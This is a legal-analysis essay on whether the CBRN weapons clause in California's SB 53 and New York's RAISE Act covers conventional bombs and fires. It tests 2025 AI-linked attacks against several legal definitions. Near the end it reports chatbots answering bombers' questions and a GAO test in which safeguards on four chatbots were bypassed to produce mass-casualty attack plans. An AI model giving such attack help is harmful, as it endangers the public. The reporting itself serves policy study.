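A conversation with a model might reveal which of these the user has in mind. A user who names a chlorine plant and asks about the people living downwind reveals much more than one who asks how to breach an unidentified steel tank. Without such details, the model may be unable to recognize a chemical attack, and the developer will have a stronger argument that the particular risk was not foreseeable. However, a developer can still foresee in general that some users will conceal their targets.

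### Why a nuclear power station is harder to classify

An attack on a nuclear power station seems similar, since the attacker uses explosives to release dangerous material already there, but the law covers it less directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon in itself when someone uses it to poison people. Federal radiation law focuses on weapons, devices and objects, and deals with attacks on nuclear facilities separately.

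Section 2332i most clearly separates the use of radioactive weapons from attacks on nuclear facilities. It forbids using a "device" and also forbids damaging a "nuclear facility" in a way that releases radioactive material or increases the risk of a release. A dispersal device must be able to cause harm "owing to its radiological properties". A conventional explosive has no such properties, so someone who uses one to bomb a nuclear power station has attacked a facility but has not used a device under this section. The list of federal terrorism crimes in the U.S. Code also includes sabotage of nuclear facilities or fuel separately from the use of weapons of mass destruction.

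A developer could therefore argue that the attacker used a conventional weapon against a nuclear target. The reactor is not a radiological weapon in any ordinary sense, since its builders designed it to keep radiation in, and a release of radiation would not turn it into a nuclear bomb.

Other federal wording supports the opposite result. Section 2332h covers any "object" intended to endanger life by releasing radiation, and a prosecutor might apply those words to the explosive charge or perhaps to the reactor. Section 832's definition of a nuclear weapon covers any weapon that "uses" nuclear material, and an attacker who wants the reactor's contents to harm people could be said to use them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is as straightforward as applying the general purpose criterion to a tank of chlorine.

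Separating weapons from attacks on facilities can also mean that similar attacks are classified differently. Section 2332i counts a vehicle carrying radioactive material as a nuclear facility. An attacker who stole the material and put it around a bomb would have a radiological weapon, while one who blew it up on the vehicle would be attacking a facility. The danger to bystanders could be much the same. This is a good reason to apply the weapons clause to both attacks when the attacker intends to release the material, but it isn't conclusive, because the clause requires a "weapon" and neither state legislature mentioned facilities.

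If the attacker wants only to cut off the electricity, there is little case for calling his bomb a radiological weapon. He may still violate section 2332i, which applies to someone who knows that his act is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. Congress can punish a person for a release he expected but did not want without classifying his bomb as a radiological weapon. AI help with such an attack would more naturally fall outside the weapons clause, even if it killed thousands.

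### The conventional explosives in a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives, which bring the nuclear material into a state where a chain reaction can begin. Although these explosives are not themselves nuclear, they are an essential part of the weapon, so expert-level help with them is assistance in the "creation" of a nuclear weapon.

Nuclear weapons count regardless of how they kill, because the weapons clause names them separately. Much of their damage comes from blast and heat, but they differ from ordinary bombs in the source of that energy.

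Requests for help with the explosives in a nuclear weapon would often be easier to recognize than similar requests about a dirty bomb. Some questions about explosives make sense only in connection with a nuclear weapon, so their purpose could be clear even if the user does not state it. General questions about mining or demolition do not indicate that purpose, and a model that answers them has not helped to create a nuclear weapon just because weapons designers use some of the same science.

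If a nuclear device's conventional explosives went off without starting a chain reaction, the blast would only scatter the nuclear material. The device would still be a nuclear weapon under section 832, because it contained nuclear material. It would also be a nuclear weapon in the ordinary sense, because its builder designed it to produce a nuclear explosion.

### A rule for explosives

Explosives count under the weapons clause when they are a means of releasing a toxic chemical, a biological agent or radioactive material to cause harm, or of producing a nuclear yield. The test is what the attacker wanted the explosion to do. If he wanted it to spread a poison, the model's help with the explosive charge counts, even if the model gave no help with the poison and the blast caused every death. Explosives meant only to cause blast, fragments or fire do not count, even if toxic fumes result.

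The rule is most certain for weapons that the attacker builds himself and for tanks of toxic chemicals that he intends to release. Applying it to nuclear power stations is the better reading when he intends to release radioactive material, but a court could reject that reading. Every case must also meet the other elements of catastrophic risk.

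## The arguments for and against reading explosives and incendiaries into the phrase

The weapons clause covers a bomb that spreads poison gas or radioactive dust because of what the bomb spreads. An ordinary bomb or firebomb spreads nothing of the kind, so covering it requires another argument. The three serious arguments are that explosives and incendiaries work by chemical reaction, that the four adjectives are shorthand for WMD, and that the laws exist to prevent mass casualties, which conventional weapons can also cause. None of them succeeds for high explosives. The case for incendiaries is slightly better, mostly because soldiers once counted fire as part of chemical warfare.

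### The chemical-reaction argument

The simplest argument for counting bombs and firebombs as chemical weapons is that they harm people through a chemical reaction, and that any weapon that does so is a chemical weapon. Bombs and firebombs do harm people this way, but the general claim about weapons is weak because it would also make firearms chemical weapons.

Firearms can cause enough casualties to meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so supporters of the chemical-reaction reading can't rely on the casualty and property thresholds to exclude them. In October 2017, a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people at a concert and wounded hundreds more. Under the chemical-reaction reading, a developer would have to treat expert-level advice on rifles as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and nothing in either law suggests that the legislators wanted that.

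A better reply is to count only weapons whose chemical reaction reaches the victim. A rifle's powder burns inside the gun and the bullet does the harm, whereas a bomb's charge reacts close to the people it kills. This test excludes firearms, but it could also exclude many bombs, which kill mainly with fragments that injure people much as bullets do. A charge that killed by blast alone would be a chemical weapon, but the same charge packed with nails might not be. The test works better for incendiaries, because their flames burn the victim directly. Protocol III defines incendiary weapons in a similar way, but it belongs to a treaty on conventional weapons.

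Technical usage gives some support to the argument that "chemical" covers explosives. Engineers and arms-control officials call ordinary explosives "chemical" to distinguish them from nuclear ones. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 asks countries to voluntarily report very large "chemical explosions" so that nobody mistakes a mining blast for a nuclear test. The weapons clause also lists "chemical" alongside "nuclear", so a lawyer could argue that "chemical" has its technical meaning there.

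However, the meaning of "chemical" depends on the noun it modifies. In "chemical explosion", it identifies the source of the energy, while in "chemical weapon", it identifies how the weapon hurts people. A mining blast is a chemical explosion, but nobody would call it a chemical weapon, even if someone set it off to commit murder.

The chemical-reaction reading would also make other words in the clause pointless. Nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives, so nearly all of them would already be "chemical". Diseases and toxins harm the body through its chemistry, so "biological" would add little. This argument closely fits a rule against reading one item in a list so broadly that it makes the others redundant, which the Supreme Court of California described in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in tap water.

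### *Bond v. United States* and ordinary meaning

The best-known judicial discussion of the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" is in *Bond v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in June 2014. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned in 2006 that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob.

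Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to give her friend a rash. The friend could easily see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. Local police did nothing about her complaints. Postal inspectors eventually put cameras around the house and filmed Bond stealing mail and putting one of the chemicals in the friend's car muffler.

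Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with violating section 229, the chemical-weapons statute. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The government argued that she had used a chemical weapon because her chemicals were toxic and assault is not a peaceful purpose. Bond argued that the statute covered only "warlike" conduct and that Congress had no power to punish hers. The federal appeals court rejected both of Bond's arguments.

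All nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them, according to Willamette Law Online's *Bond v. United States* (2014). States normally prosecute local assaults, so Roberts required a clear indication that Congress meant section 229 to reach them, and he found none. He treated the statute as ambiguous because its definition was improbably broad for the term it defined, reading it literally would have serious consequences, and a law implementing a treaty on warfare and terrorism did not appear to need such a broad reading. He did not decide whether the treaty itself covered Bond's conduct.

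Roberts also relied on ordinary English. He wrote that an educated speaker would not describe Bond's crime as involving a chemical weapon, and that using a chemical weapon is a "very different idea" from using a chemical in a way that causes some harm. The ordinary meaning depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances. Bond's chemicals were not the sort that people associate with chemical warfare, and smearing them on a doorknob out of jealousy was not "combat". In a passage reproduced by the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, Roberts added that the same chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply.

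The truck bomb meets only half of this test. Killing 60 people is much closer to warfare than a quarrel over a love affair is, but people don't think of ordinary explosives when they speak of chemical warfare. Roberts opened his opinion with *Gassed*, John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas in the First World War. High explosives killed far more soldiers in that war than gas did, yet Roberts treated only toxic chemicals as the subject of the international ban.

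Someone arguing for inclusion could still quote *Bond*, because the Court gave weight to how serious the attack was. But the Court used the lack of seriousness to exclude a poisoning from the category, holding that a toxic chemical was not enough without the right circumstances. That holding does not imply that an attack without a toxic chemical can qualify because of its circumstances.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct because it met Congress's definition of "chemical weapon", which made the phrase's ordinary meaning irrelevant. The law firm Wiggin and Dana quotes him calling the majority's approach "result-driven antitextualism". The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* reports his complaint that the majority "reasons backwards" by using a law's disruptive effects to find ambiguity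 in a clear text. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of his opinion, and Justice Samuel Alito joined the part on the statute's meaning. All three voted for Bond only because they thought Congress lacked the power to punish her conduct.

The majority answered that a court may consult the ordinary meaning of a defined term when the breadth of the definition creates ambiguity, and the U.S. Supreme Court included this answer in its official summary of the case.

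This disagreement matters much less for the state AI laws. Scalia objected to using ordinary meaning to override a definition, and the weapons clause has no definition to override, so he and Roberts would both start from ordinary meaning. The disagreement would matter more if a court borrowed the federal definition in section 229F. The argument that a poisonous explosive becomes a chemical weapon in a murderer's hands depends on the kind of literal reading that three justices accepted in *Bond* and six rejected.

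*Bond* does not bind a state court interpreting state law, and Roberts's concern about federal interference with the states would not arise there. His observations about English usage are still useful, since people in California and New York presumably mean the same thing by "chemical weapon" as people elsewhere.

### The WMD-shorthand argument

Officials often treat "CBRN weapons" and "WMD" as synonyms, and the main federal criminal statute on WMD, section 2332a, includes bombs and firebombs. If the state legislators used "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" to mean "WMD", they could have meant to include bombs too.

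This argument uses two meanings of WMD. People who equate WMD with CBRN weapons are usually relying on a definition without explosives. For example, the opening sentence of the White House strategy of December 2002, which Carus says led to Strategic Command's assignment on WMD, explains the term as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Section 2332a, by contrast, lists bombs as a separate item. A definition that includes ordinary bombs is therefore broader than "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear."

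A passage in *Bond* could cause the same confusion. The Court quotes the preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mentions the elimination of "all types of weapons of mass destruction". The preamble treats chemical weapons as one type of WMD, but that doesn't mean every WMD is a chemical weapon.

The wording suggests that legislators did not mean to include explosives and incendiaries. "Weapon of mass destruction" is shorter and more familiar than "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon," so a drafter looking for shorthand would be unlikely to choose the longer, more specific phrase. The best argument on the other side is that legislators do not compare federal definitions as they write. They may have wanted to name the weapons that terrorists use to kill crowds and assumed that these included bombs, as anyone who has read about bombers facing WMD charges might.

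Even if a California judge accepted that the clause means WMD, they would have little reason to use the federal criminal definition, because the state's Penal Code has its own, which leaves out most bombs. A supporter of the shorthand argument would have to show both that the legislature meant WMD and that it meant the federal definition.

### The mass-casualty argument

The strongest policy argument for including explosives and incendiaries is that the laws aim to prevent AI-assisted disasters with more than 50 victims, and bombs and fires can cause such disasters. A court that wants to carry out the laws' purpose should therefore read the phrase to cover them.

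Bombs and fires can cause mass casualties, as the firebombing of Tokyo showed. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, and one in Mogadishu in October 2017 killed more than 500. By comparison, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, probably the best-known chemical attack by terrorists, killed about 13. Someone who read only the casualty threshold might reasonably expect bombs to be the usual way of reaching it.

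Some supporters described SB 53 in similarly general terms. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the vote in the state Assembly, reprints a letter from the AI company Anthropic. The company described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" and did not mention any kind of weapon. But Anthropic was summarizing the bill, and a company's summary is poor evidence of what legislators meant by a particular clause.

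But the legislatures specified the types of weapon as well as the number of victims. If any weapon able to kill more than 50 people met the weapons clause, the words "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" would have no effect. A court cannot carry out a law's purpose by ignoring the limits the legislature put on it.

California's findings are consistent with a narrower aim. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of risks. These correspond closely to cyberattacks, the weapons clause and a model's evasion of control. The word "including" shows that the list is incomplete, so the list alone does not exclude bombs. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* shows that New York's legislature kept the general warning about catastrophic risks but dropped the examples.

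A supporter of including explosives and incendiaries could answer that these are transparency laws, so reading them broadly does little harm. A developer would have to describe its policy on one more kind of misuse, test for it and perhaps report an incident. A narrow reading could leave the state uninformed about the most common kind of mass-casualty attack. The first version of New York's RAISE Act banned some releases and had penalties of up to $30 million, so a court might have had more reason to read that version narrowly.

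This is a good argument for amending the laws but a weaker one about what they already mean, since a large developer can still face civil penalties and should be able to tell from the text what it must cover. The legislators may also have had a reason to stop at CBRN weapons. Attackers have built large conventional bombs for decades without AI, while a lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle to making a nerve agent or a dangerous pathogen. Neither legislature stated this reason, but it would explain why the clause covers only "expert-level" help and why both laws exclude publicly available information.

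### Reading a list of four

Judges in California and New York use similar rules to interpret undefined words. They begin with ordinary meaning, give established legal terms their legal sense, read the items in a list together, avoid adding what the legislature omitted, and try to read related statutes consistently. New York courts often take these rules from *McKinney's Statutes*, a treatise on interpretation. California has put some of them into legislation, such as Section 1858 of its Code of Civil Procedure, which forbids a judge "to insert what has been omitted" from a statute.

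Ordinary and legal meaning sometimes conflict, as they did in *Bond*, but they agree about the truck bomb. Ordinary speakers call it a bomb, and none of the legal definitions, including those in the states' own criminal codes, clearly classifies it as a chemical weapon. A court would therefore not need to decide which meaning should prevail.

The ordinary meaning is a little less clear for incendiaries than for explosives, because some dictionaries include incendiaries in "chemical warfare". The legal meaning is equally clear for both. A judge who considered "chemical weapon" an established legal term would give the dictionaries little weight.

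Both sides can use the rule that listed items are read together. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons poison, infect or irradiate people, and an explosive does none of these. But nuclear weapons do not fit that pattern well, because they kill largely by blast and heat. The best argument supporters of inclusion can make from the rule is that the four items share an ability to cause mass death, and that a large truck bomb has it too. Still, courts normally use the rule to choose between possible meanings of a listed word. It does not allow them to add a fifth item because that item resembles the other four.

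The clause also has no general ending such as "or other weapon capable of causing mass casualties". Drafters in both states knew how to broaden a provision, but they added no such language beside the four adjectives. Elsewhere, New York's rulemaking section introduces examples with "including but not limited to", and both definitions of catastrophic risk expressly extend "theft" to theft by false pretense.

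The omission of explosives is stronger evidence that the legislatures meant to exclude them because a well-known alternative was available. Anyone familiar with weapons policy would have known the term CBRNE, in which the E stands for explosives, and Ohio's criminal law had already added explosive devices to the same four adjectives. Still, perhaps nobody in either legislature thought about explosives at all.

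AI policies also vary in whether they name explosives. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, warns that frontier AI systems could contribute to the development of "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons". President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, listed the four CBRN categories without explosives, as does the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy names high-yield explosives as well as CBRN weapons. Officials and companies that want to cover explosives generally add the word.

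The White House plan appeared while SB 53 was before the California legislature. Legislators rewrote the bill's definition of catastrophic risk that September and did not add explosives. This suggests they were content with the four categories, but it does not suggest that they had compared the bill with the federal plan and rejected the plan's approach.

A lawyer could use the same comparison to argue that California should follow the federal view of AI risks. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions where that suits the law's purposes. But those recommendations concern only which models and developers the law covers, and the White House plan is a policy document that does not define terms in state law.

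### How the wording changed

California's weapons wording goes back to SB 1047, a stricter AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. The table compares the main versions of both states' laws.

| Version | Wording on CBRN weapons | Number of victims | Other wording that might cover a bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Creation or use" | "Mass casualties" | Other grave harms "of comparable severity" |
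| SB 53, July 2025 | Expert-level assistance in "creation or release" | More than 100 | A model's own conduct, if it would be a serious or violent felony |
| SB 53, enacted | Same as July 2025 | More than 50 | A model's own conduct, if it would be murder or assault |
| RAISE Act, first version | "Creation or use" | 100 or more | A model's own conduct, if it would be one of many crimes or aiding one |
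| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | More than 50 | Same as SB 53 |

SB 1047 had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to those it listed. An AI-assisted truck bombing that killed hundreds of people would probably have qualified, even if "chemical" did not cover explosives. SB 53's author had already used this wording, which could cover conventional weapons, in SB 1047, but the legislature passed SB 53 without it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described the new bill as narrower than its predecessor.

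This is useful evidence but not proof, because SB 1047 never became law and SB 53 differs from it in many other ways. Wiener may have removed the catch-all because it was vague, without considering explosives.

The changes to SB 53 itself are more informative. The July version defined catastrophic risk by reference to four "dangerous capabilities", which included the weapons clause and a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In September, the legislature moved the capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and limited the cyberattack item to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it left the wording of the weapons clause unchanged.

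As a result, the weapons clause became the only part of the definition that deals specifically with helping a person do harm. The legislature had considered a broader rule on assistance and narrowed it. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among several that narrowed the bill in response to opposition. A court should therefore be reluctant to widen the clause to cover help with weapons in general.

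The September amendments narrowed other wording that might have applied to bombings. The July version covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law covers only a single incident, so a campaign of small bombings is now harder to include. The July version also covered a model that committed any serious or violent felony with limited human intervention, and California's list of serious felonies includes arson and setting off explosives with intent to injure. The enacted provision covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft. A deadly bombing could still be murder, but this provision concerns a model's own conduct, not its advice to a human bomber.

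The first version of New York's RAISE Act supported a better argument for covering a chatbot's advice to a bomber. The text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human had done it. The crimes included "aiding and abetting" another crime. If nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers before it sent them, a prosecutor could have argued that its help was conduct of this kind. A developer could have replied that the bomber's own part in the conversation was a meaningful human intervention.

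The 2026 amendment removed the words on aiding and abetting before either argument reached a court. The earlier text might have covered AI help with any serious crime, while the new text mentions help only for CBRN weapons. This change is some of the best historical evidence against reading explosives and incendiaries into New York's phrase. The evidence is limited, because New York was adopting California's text as a whole and the legislature may not have considered this effect.

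The amendment also changed "creation or use" to "creation or release". A person can use any weapon, but "release" suits gas, germs or radioactive dust better than a truck bomb. The change is only limited evidence that the phrase excludes conventional explosives, because "release" is also an odd word for using a nuclear weapon, which the clause expressly covers, and "creation" can describe building a bomb.

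Opponents of SB 53 do not seem to have worried that the phrase might cover explosives. In a letter excerpted in the California Assembly's floor analysis, business groups complained about trade secrets, the reporting deadline, penalties and the vagueness of "specific and substantial danger", but the excerpts contain no objection to the weapons clause. Companies that expected to have to assess every kind of bomb might have mentioned it, though lobbyists leave out many things and the analysis does not print the whole letter.

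### Who can settle the meaning

New York's new office will be able to clarify the phrase once the law takes effect, because it can adopt rules "as needed" (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The office reports to the head of the Department of Financial Services, who can also make regulations interpreting the state's financial laws and "any other applicable law" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 302*). Those other laws probably include the RAISE Act, since the legislature told the department to implement it.

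A regulation defining chemical weapons as those that harm people by toxicity would be easy to defend, but adding ordinary explosives to the definition would make it much riskier. New York courts give weight to an agency's technical expertise, but they decide plain questions of statutory meaning for themselves, and an agency cannot use its rulemaking power to change a statute.

Rulemaking is a safer way for the office to get information about explosives, because it would not have to claim that a bomb is a chemical weapon. The act's rulemaking section says the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. For example, the office could propose that developers disclose whether they test their models for help with conventional bombs, though a developer might object that this goes beyond catastrophic risk.

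California's agencies have less power. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In September, the legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology on which models and developers to cover. Neither arrangement covers the weapons clause. The department could mention the problem in a report, but only the legislature could change the text.

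The California Attorney General can influence the meaning of the clause in other ways. Only that office can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so its choice of cases will affect which interpretations reach a judge. It can also issue formal legal opinions at the request of legislators and certain other officials, which California courts treat as persuasive but not binding. An employee could also bring the question to court by suing over retaliation for warning that a model gave expert-level help with bombs.

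The RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations, so bombing victims could not use it to get a court to interpret the clause. They could still sue under other laws, where the developer's duties would not depend on the meaning of "chemical weapon".

Agencies may interpret the phrase before any court does. A developer that reports a critical safety incident must explain why it qualifies, so a report on a bombing would show how the developer reads the clause. The public might never see that explanation, because both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Both states' yearly reports will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

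Published frameworks are more likely to show how companies interpret the phrase. If a large developer removes explosives from its framework and the change is material, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The developer could say that the legal definition excludes conventional explosives, which would give the Attorney General a clear position to accept or challenge.

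Federal reporting rules could also extend state reporting duties to explosives for some developers. Both states let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can choose to follow instead of the state's, if it is at least substantially equivalent and is meant to address catastrophic risk. If a designated standard covered CBRNE incidents, a developer that chose it would have to report qualifying bombings. Failing to report them would violate state law, even though the weapons clause lists only four kinds of weapon.

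## AI-assisted bombings and fires tested against each definition

Investigators have found that several people behind bombings and fires since January 2025 used AI chatbots, in some cases to research explosives. None of these attacks would have met the state definition of catastrophic risk. All involved conventional explosives or fire, which the weapons clause does not cover, and each would also have failed to meet at least one other requirement. The Oklahoma City bombing involved no AI, but if a frontier model had given expert help, weapon type would have been the only requirement the attack failed to meet.

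The AI cases below are only a sample, and all date from 2025, before either state law took effect. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

### What attackers asked chatbots

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, U.S. Army Special Forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before the blast. Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was undamaged, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*.

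The local sheriff said Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The sheriff knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI responded that its systems provide publicly available information and warn against harmful or illegal activities, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT*. Police concluded that Livelsberger had acted alone, so there was nobody to prosecute.

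On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and destroying the building. Four bystanders went to the hospital and later returned home, the Long Beach Post reported. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* reports that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions about four months before the bombing. The announcement does not name the application or describe its answers.

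Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with providing material support to terrorists for allegedly sending Bartkus ingredients for explosives. The crime has a maximum sentence of 15 years. The case ended before trial when Park died in custody in June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

The deadliest of the AI-linked bombings was a car bomb explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi, India, on November 10, 2025. Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast Probe* reports 11 deaths, while Zee News' *Red Fort blast case* reports that 15 civilians and the bomber died and more than 30 people were injured.

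India's National Investigation Agency alleges that Jasir Bilal Wani, whom it calls the group's "in-house engineer", used ChatGPT and YouTube to research rockets and explosives, and bought components of the kind used in the car bomb. These allegations do not show that ChatGPT contributed to that bomb, because the group was developing and testing several weapons. A special court accepted the agency's case in August 2026. *Red Fort blast* (Singh, 2026) lists charges under Indian laws on terrorism, explosives, arms and damage to public property.

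The Palisades Fire in Los Angeles is different because the chatbot is not known to have helped anyone start it. Prosecutors said that Jonathan Rinderknecht lit a small fire on January 1, 2025, which firefighters suppressed but which smouldered underground and flared up six days later. The resulting fire killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures. A federal jury convicted Rinderknecht in November 2026 of arson and destroying property by fire, after an earlier jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal. He faces 5 to 40 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*.

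Months before the fire, Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT for a picture of people fleeing a burning forest. On the night of the fire, while reporting it, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start one. ChatGPT answered "Yes", according to Landymore's *Suspect Fantasized About Arson on ChatGPT Before Setting Deadly Fire*. Prosecutors treated the question as an attempt to create an innocent explanation.

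### Two bombings without AI

On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people and injured hundreds more. Congress had made using a WMD a federal crime seven months earlier, in section 2332a. Prosecutors charged Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols under that section, and separate juries convicted both men of conspiring to use a WMD. McVeigh's jury also convicted him of using one, and the federal government executed him in 2001.

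Two bombs at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013, killed three people and injured more than 250, according to Townhall's *ISIS-Inspired NYC Terrorists Formally Charged, Offer Startling Admission to Police* (2026). Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, the surviving bomber, under section 2332a. A jury convicted him in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to death.

Federal prosecutors still use the section for small homemade bombs. In March 2026 they charged two men, aged 18 and 19, with using a WMD in New York City after one of them allegedly threw a lit device into a crowd. According to the complaint, he told officers he had hoped for something "even bigger" than the Boston attack. Neither case has a known connection to AI.

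### The cases against four definitions

The table considers only the type of weapon. It leaves aside the state laws' other requirements and the jurisdictional limits on federal charges.

| Case | Chemical weapon under the Convention | WMD under section 2332a | WMD under surveillance law | Listed weapon under the state clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2025 | No | Probably | Doubtful | No |
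| Palm Springs, 2025 | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Delhi, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Palisades Fire, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boston, 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the attackers is known to have relied on poison, so the Convention and the state clause lead to the same result in every row. The Justice Department says Park shipped "explosive precursors", and Singh says the Delhi bomb contained "chemical explosives", but neither phrase refers to poison. The FBI calls the Palm Springs bomb a "destructive device", the same term as the federal category that makes an ordinary bomb a WMD.

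The Las Vegas explosion is the hardest to classify under section 2332a. A vehicle full of fireworks and fuel looks like an explosive or incendiary bomb, but the definition excludes devices not designed as weapons. Officials said Livelsberger's writings showed he did not intend to kill anyone else, so a defense lawyer could have argued that the truck was a violent spectacle rather than a weapon. That argument would probably have failed, because he chose to explode the truck outside an occupied hotel. His intentions do make it doubtful that the device meets the surveillance-law definition, and it is unclear whether it could have caused mass casualties.

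Bartkus's bomb injured few people but destroyed a building, so it may well have been able to cause mass casualties in a busier place. A bomb with that capability meets the surveillance-law definition.

The Palisades Fire fits none of the definitions because the case involved no known weapon. Lighting dry vegetation is arson, but both federal WMD definitions require a weapon or device. A firebomb is a destructive device, so the result might be different if someone had thrown one into the same vegetation, even if the fire burned the same number of homes.

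### Scale, and what counts as a serious injury

Even if the weapons clause covered explosives and fire, the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks would not have met the casualty threshold. Counting the attackers, eight people were killed or injured in Las Vegas and five in Palm Springs. Neither attack is likely to have caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The Delhi bombing came closer to the threshold. On the higher count of 16 deaths, which includes the bomber, it would have met the threshold if at least 35 survivors had serious injuries. On the lower count of 11 deaths, it would have needed at least 40. Neither state law excludes an attacker from the total.

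The Palisades Fire killed too few people to meet the death threshold, but it easily met the property threshold, with damage that federal prosecutors estimated at $25 billion. A developer could argue that the damage did not come from a single incident, since firefighters suppressed the first fire and six days passed before the second. The jury's verdict supports treating the two fires as one incident, because prosecutors argued that the first never fully went out.

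Whether the Boston bombing meets the threshold depends on how many of the injuries count as "serious". Three people died, so at least 48 others would need to have been seriously injured, and neither AI law defines the term. California's Penal Code uses "serious bodily injury" for harms such as broken bones, concussion and wounds that need extensive stitching. New York's Penal Law is stricter and generally requires a substantial risk of death or lasting harm. If each state's courts borrowed their own criminal definition, the same bombing could meet the threshold in California but not in New York, even though the AI laws use the same words. The use of two bombs matters less, because they exploded seconds apart on the same street as parts of one attack.

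A developer's risk assessments must cover foreseeable harm, even after an attack that kills few people. If a terrorist used a model to make a nerve agent that worked badly and killed one person, the developer would need to assess whether the next attacker could kill 60. A failed car bombing would not create this duty under the weapons clause.

### Expert help or public information

The chatbot's contribution would be another obstacle in most of the AI cases. Livelsberger's known questions were largely about quantities, shopping and the law. They didn't require an expert, since a shop assistant or a search engine could also answer them, and OpenAI's statement closely matches the exclusion for publicly accessible information. The Las Vegas case would therefore probably fail on all four disputed points: weapon type, casualties, expert-level help and public availability.

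The Palm Springs attack is harder to judge. Bartkus asked about making explosions, which is closer to the kind of assistance the clause describes, but the application's answers could have ranged from a refusal to detailed advice. The attack clearly doesn't meet the weapon type and casualty requirements, and the other two points are unresolved. In the Delhi case, Wani allegedly used YouTube as well as ChatGPT, which suggests that at least some of the information he wanted was public. That case doesn't meet the weapon type requirement and may not meet the casualty requirement, and there is no clear evidence that ChatGPT helped with the car bomb.

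The Palisades Fire does not qualify, because of both the weapon type and the help the AI gave. A picture and a one-word answer about fault are not expert-level assistance, and neither materially contributed to the fire. The result is the same whether or not the answer was publicly available.

Tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, are better evidence of what chatbots can supply. In spring 2026, GAO investigators bypassed the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), two of the four produced plans for mass-casualty bombings, and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid with drones or firearms. Each took less than 12 hours.

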